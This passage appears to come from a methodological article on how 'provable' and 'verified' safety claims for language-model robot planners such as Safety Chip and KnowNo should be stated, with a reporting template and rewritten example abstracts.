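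The two Moderate claims are that agents do badly on a safety test and that their formulas follow the grammar of LTL. Neither is a claim that some method makes agents safe.

Even these ratings are generous. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues start at High because they consider a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring closer to a controlled study. They advise readers who prefer to start at Low to lower every rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so starting there would lower both Moderate claims to Very Low.

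The rating for enforcement applies to a measured compliance rate, and it means that the true rate in other settings is likely to differ a lot from 100%. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem behind runtime monitors, which needs no replication.

The ratings also cover fewer robots than the survey's subject suggests. Dantas and colleagues screened 71 papers from 2022 to 2026, read 47 in full and kept 38, including LogicGuard but not the Safety Chip, RoboGuard, SELP or KnowNo. Yet they write in their abstract that "no system" gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. That may be true if a guarantee has to cover the specification, but a survey that omits those four systems can't establish it.

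In May 2026, a single reviewer chose the 38 studies for the survey by Dantas and colleagues. In September, three of the authors, including that reviewer, repeated the search and judged the 37 papers it returned. They mostly agreed with each other. But of the 21 papers that all three accepted, 11 were missing from the original 38, and only one of these had appeared too late for the first search. All three also rejected three papers that the survey includes. Dantas and colleagues disclose this in detail. Because of the missing papers, the survey's particular findings are easier to trust than its claims about what the field lacks.

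### When the plan passes and the run fails

The specification can be right and the run can still go wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose survey covers robot arms that carry out long tasks, distinguish four kinds of safety:

- **Semantic safety** concerns what the robot takes the instruction and the objects to mean.
- **Procedural safety** concerns the order of the steps and whether each step's preconditions hold.
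- **Operational safety** concerns whether the robot should still be working on its own at all.
- **Physical safety** concerns harm to people, the robot, objects or the surroundings.

A formula about a list of actions mostly addresses procedural safety. For example, a robot clearing a table might mistake a thin glass for a plastic cup. The mistake does no harm while the robot plans, drives to the table and reaches out. The glass breaks several steps after the error, when the gripper closes with a force suitable for plastic, even though every step was in the right order. Kim and colleagues stress that errors in long tasks can stay hidden like this, and that a robot may behave dangerously and still finish its task.

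Kim and colleagues don't accept reliability as evidence of safety unless researchers connect it to a particular hazard. By this standard, KnowNo's completion rate for sorting toy food is evidence that the robot is useful. To make it evidence of safety, Ren and colleagues would need to report how often asking for help prevented a dangerous mistake, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Kim and colleagues also leave out jailbreaks and other attacks, which they treat as security problems. A robot could therefore do well on all four kinds of safety in their survey and still obey a malicious user.

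Each run also needs a judge, which is Li and colleagues' term for whoever or whatever decides whether the run went well. In their example, a robot putting a moka pot on a stove has to lift the pot, get it to the burner and leave it upright. The judge can be a program, a simulator, a person or another model, and any of these can be wrong. On the FailBench benchmark, the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector recognises, so guessing would give 0.5.

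A judge with this score can distort a measured rate in either direction. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs:

| Detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 | Failures it reports | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every success and 54% of failures | 27 | 2.7% |
| Recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures | About 257 | 25.7% |

The true rate is 5% in both rows. FailBench tests whether detectors recognise failed tasks, and recognising danger may be easier or harder. But a safety rate that relies on such a detector means little unless the researchers also report how often the detector is wrong.

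The definition of success can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed runs in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A robot might put the pot on the stove as asked but fail because the success condition also required the handle to point left. This kind of error makes a robot look less capable than it is, but in a safety rule it could make the robot seem safer than it is.

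In slides for *Position* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Katz, Kokel and colleagues ask researchers who use language models for planning to define the problem and its assumptions, state formal guarantees where possible, and have an independent, sound validator check the plans. They also distinguish soundness from completeness. A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, while a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. A planner that never returns a plan is therefore sound but not complete.

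Independent validation would improve the Safety Chip and VerAct, where the program that blocks violations may also decide what counts as one. A separate validator could find a bug in that program, but it would repeat any mistake in a formula they share and miss any object that a shared camera misses. To check physical safety, the validator would have to measure what happened in the room.

### Keep "provable", or reserve "safe"?

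These objections don't settle which terms researchers should use. One position is that "provable" should keep its usual meaning in formal methods, where a provable result can depend on assumptions. If such results didn't count as provable, nothing about a real robot would. Readers would then lose a convenient way to tell a theorem from a count of test runs, a distinction worth keeping, as the title of VerAct shows.

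The other position is that researchers should reserve "safe" for claims about the physical system. A title or headline has little room for conditions, so people outside the field will remember whatever the word suggests to them. The advice to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" follows the same reasoning. But the change would make it harder for researchers to find each other's work, because they rely on established terms such as "safety property" and "safety filter". A strict rule would also deny the word to researchers who have partly justified it, such as those who have calculated whether a robot can stop before it reaches someone but haven't yet measured its brakes.

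The wider AI safety field disagrees about whether a proof could ever justify calling a system physically safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable general AI, because even an extremely intelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that checks for a proof before it acts, such as a GPU that runs only code with a proof attached, or a plane that won't fly into buildings. The GPU's check mainly involves a file, but a proof about the plane's flight depends on a model of its position, the buildings and the wind, and that model may be wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that engineers have known such practical limits for decades, and recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A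 supporter of provable safety, replying on the forum LessWrong, agrees with most of the critique's specific points but expects AI systems to become much more sophisticated at mathematics over the next decade. That would make proofs easier to produce, but the plane's model could still be missing a crane put up that morning.

The two positions on vocabulary conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different words. Researchers can keep "provably" for results that have a proof and replace "safe" with the property they proved. Tegmark and Omohundro use "Provably Safe" in their title, but they define a more suitable term, "provably compliant", to mean that a system provably meets certain formal specifications. "Provably compliant with ten household rules" accurately describes the Safety Chip under its assumptions, and it makes a reader wonder what the rules are. If a rule concerns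 injuries, the paper can name the injury.

This compromise wouldn't satisfy everyone, because "provably" can mislead people even without "safe", as the dispute over VIPER showed. A press office might also change "compliant" back to "safe" because it sounds friendlier, but then at least the exaggeration wouldn't come from the paper.

### What a claim should state

The objections suggest six pieces of information that belong with any claim about a verified or guaranteed plan. In one sentence, the template is:

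> We checked [what] against [which specification], which [whom] wrote and [whom] verified, in [which model], with [what probability or test count], excluding [what].

Here is how it applies to a system with a satisfied formula and one with a coverage bound:

| What to state | Safety Chip | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody checked | Each action, before the robot carried it out | Whether the options include the correct plan |
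| Specification | Up to ten LTL rules about places and objects | The options marked as correct in each scenario |
| Who wrote and verified it | GPT-4 translated the rules from English, and experts checked the formulas | The researchers marked the options |
| Model | True-or-false propositions, with correct values and predictable actions | A text description of the scene, and new tasks that resemble the calibration tasks |
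| Probability or test count | A proof for accepted actions, and no violations in 20 simulated tasks and two on Spot | At least the coverage that the user chooses |
| Exclusions | Errors of perception, mechanical failures, speed and force | Errors of perception, failed skills and wrong answers from the person |

The row on who verified the specification addresses false assurance. For measured results, the row on test counts should also include the judge and its error rate. Li and colleagues say current reports rarely give these. A count of zero failures should appear with the number of trials, so that readers can work out the upper bound on the failure rate.

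Researchers can fill in this template with little extra work. Xu and colleagues already give most of the information for SafeInferCom, including what the verifier leaves out. Any list of exclusions will always be incomplete, because people can list only the failures they have thought of, so it helps to state what the claim covers too. Readers can then assume that everything else is excluded.

Completing the template doesn't show that a rule is good, since the parent who wrote the faulty knife rule could have filled in every row correctly. It also doesn't replace certification.

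### Two abstracts rewritten

In the Safety Chip abstract, the claim is that the system "strictly adheres to the safety constraints". With the template, it becomes:

The monitor provably blocks every action that would violate a linear temporal logic (LTL) rule, if it correctly reads all propositions and predicts each action's effects. When experts had checked the formulas, the robots broke no rules in 20 simulated household tasks and two tasks on a Spot. The rules did not limit speed or force.

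The new version separates the proof from the tests, so a nursing home manager could see that the tests involved rules about household tasks and that a robot could follow all of them while moving too fast. An engineer could also see which two assumptions to test next.

It is also about three times as long as most sentences in an abstract and makes the system sound less impressive. That impression is partly unfair to the Safety Chip. The proof covers any number of tasks and any rule the Safety Chip's language can express, but a reader may remember only the 22 tasks. The last sentence also draws attention to something the researchers never claimed to do, though few papers on language-model planners would look better with the same sentence added.

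The KnowNo abstract has a 24-word sentence that promises "statistical guarantees on task completion while minimizing human help". It could read:

> For new tasks from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, KnowNo includes the correct plan among its options with at least the probability the user chooses. The robot completes tasks at least that often if its description of the scene is accurate, its skills work, and the person it asks answers correctly.

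A reader of this version would be less surprised that the kitchen robot's plans met the target but its completed tasks didn't, because the second sentence includes the condition that the robot's skills work. Someone who wanted to use KnowNo in a workshop would also learn not to calibrate it with kitchen tasks.

The rewritten sentences omit the point about human help. The original isn't very informative either, since "minimizing" could describe a robot that asks once a week or one that asks in most trials, as the kitchen robot did. The measured percentage would be better than either version.

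Abstracts have word limits, and few researchers will want to use more than 50 words on one claim. Ren and colleagues could have kept their sentence and added the eight words "assuming accurate perception, working skills and correct answers", though this leaves out the condition about new kinds of task.
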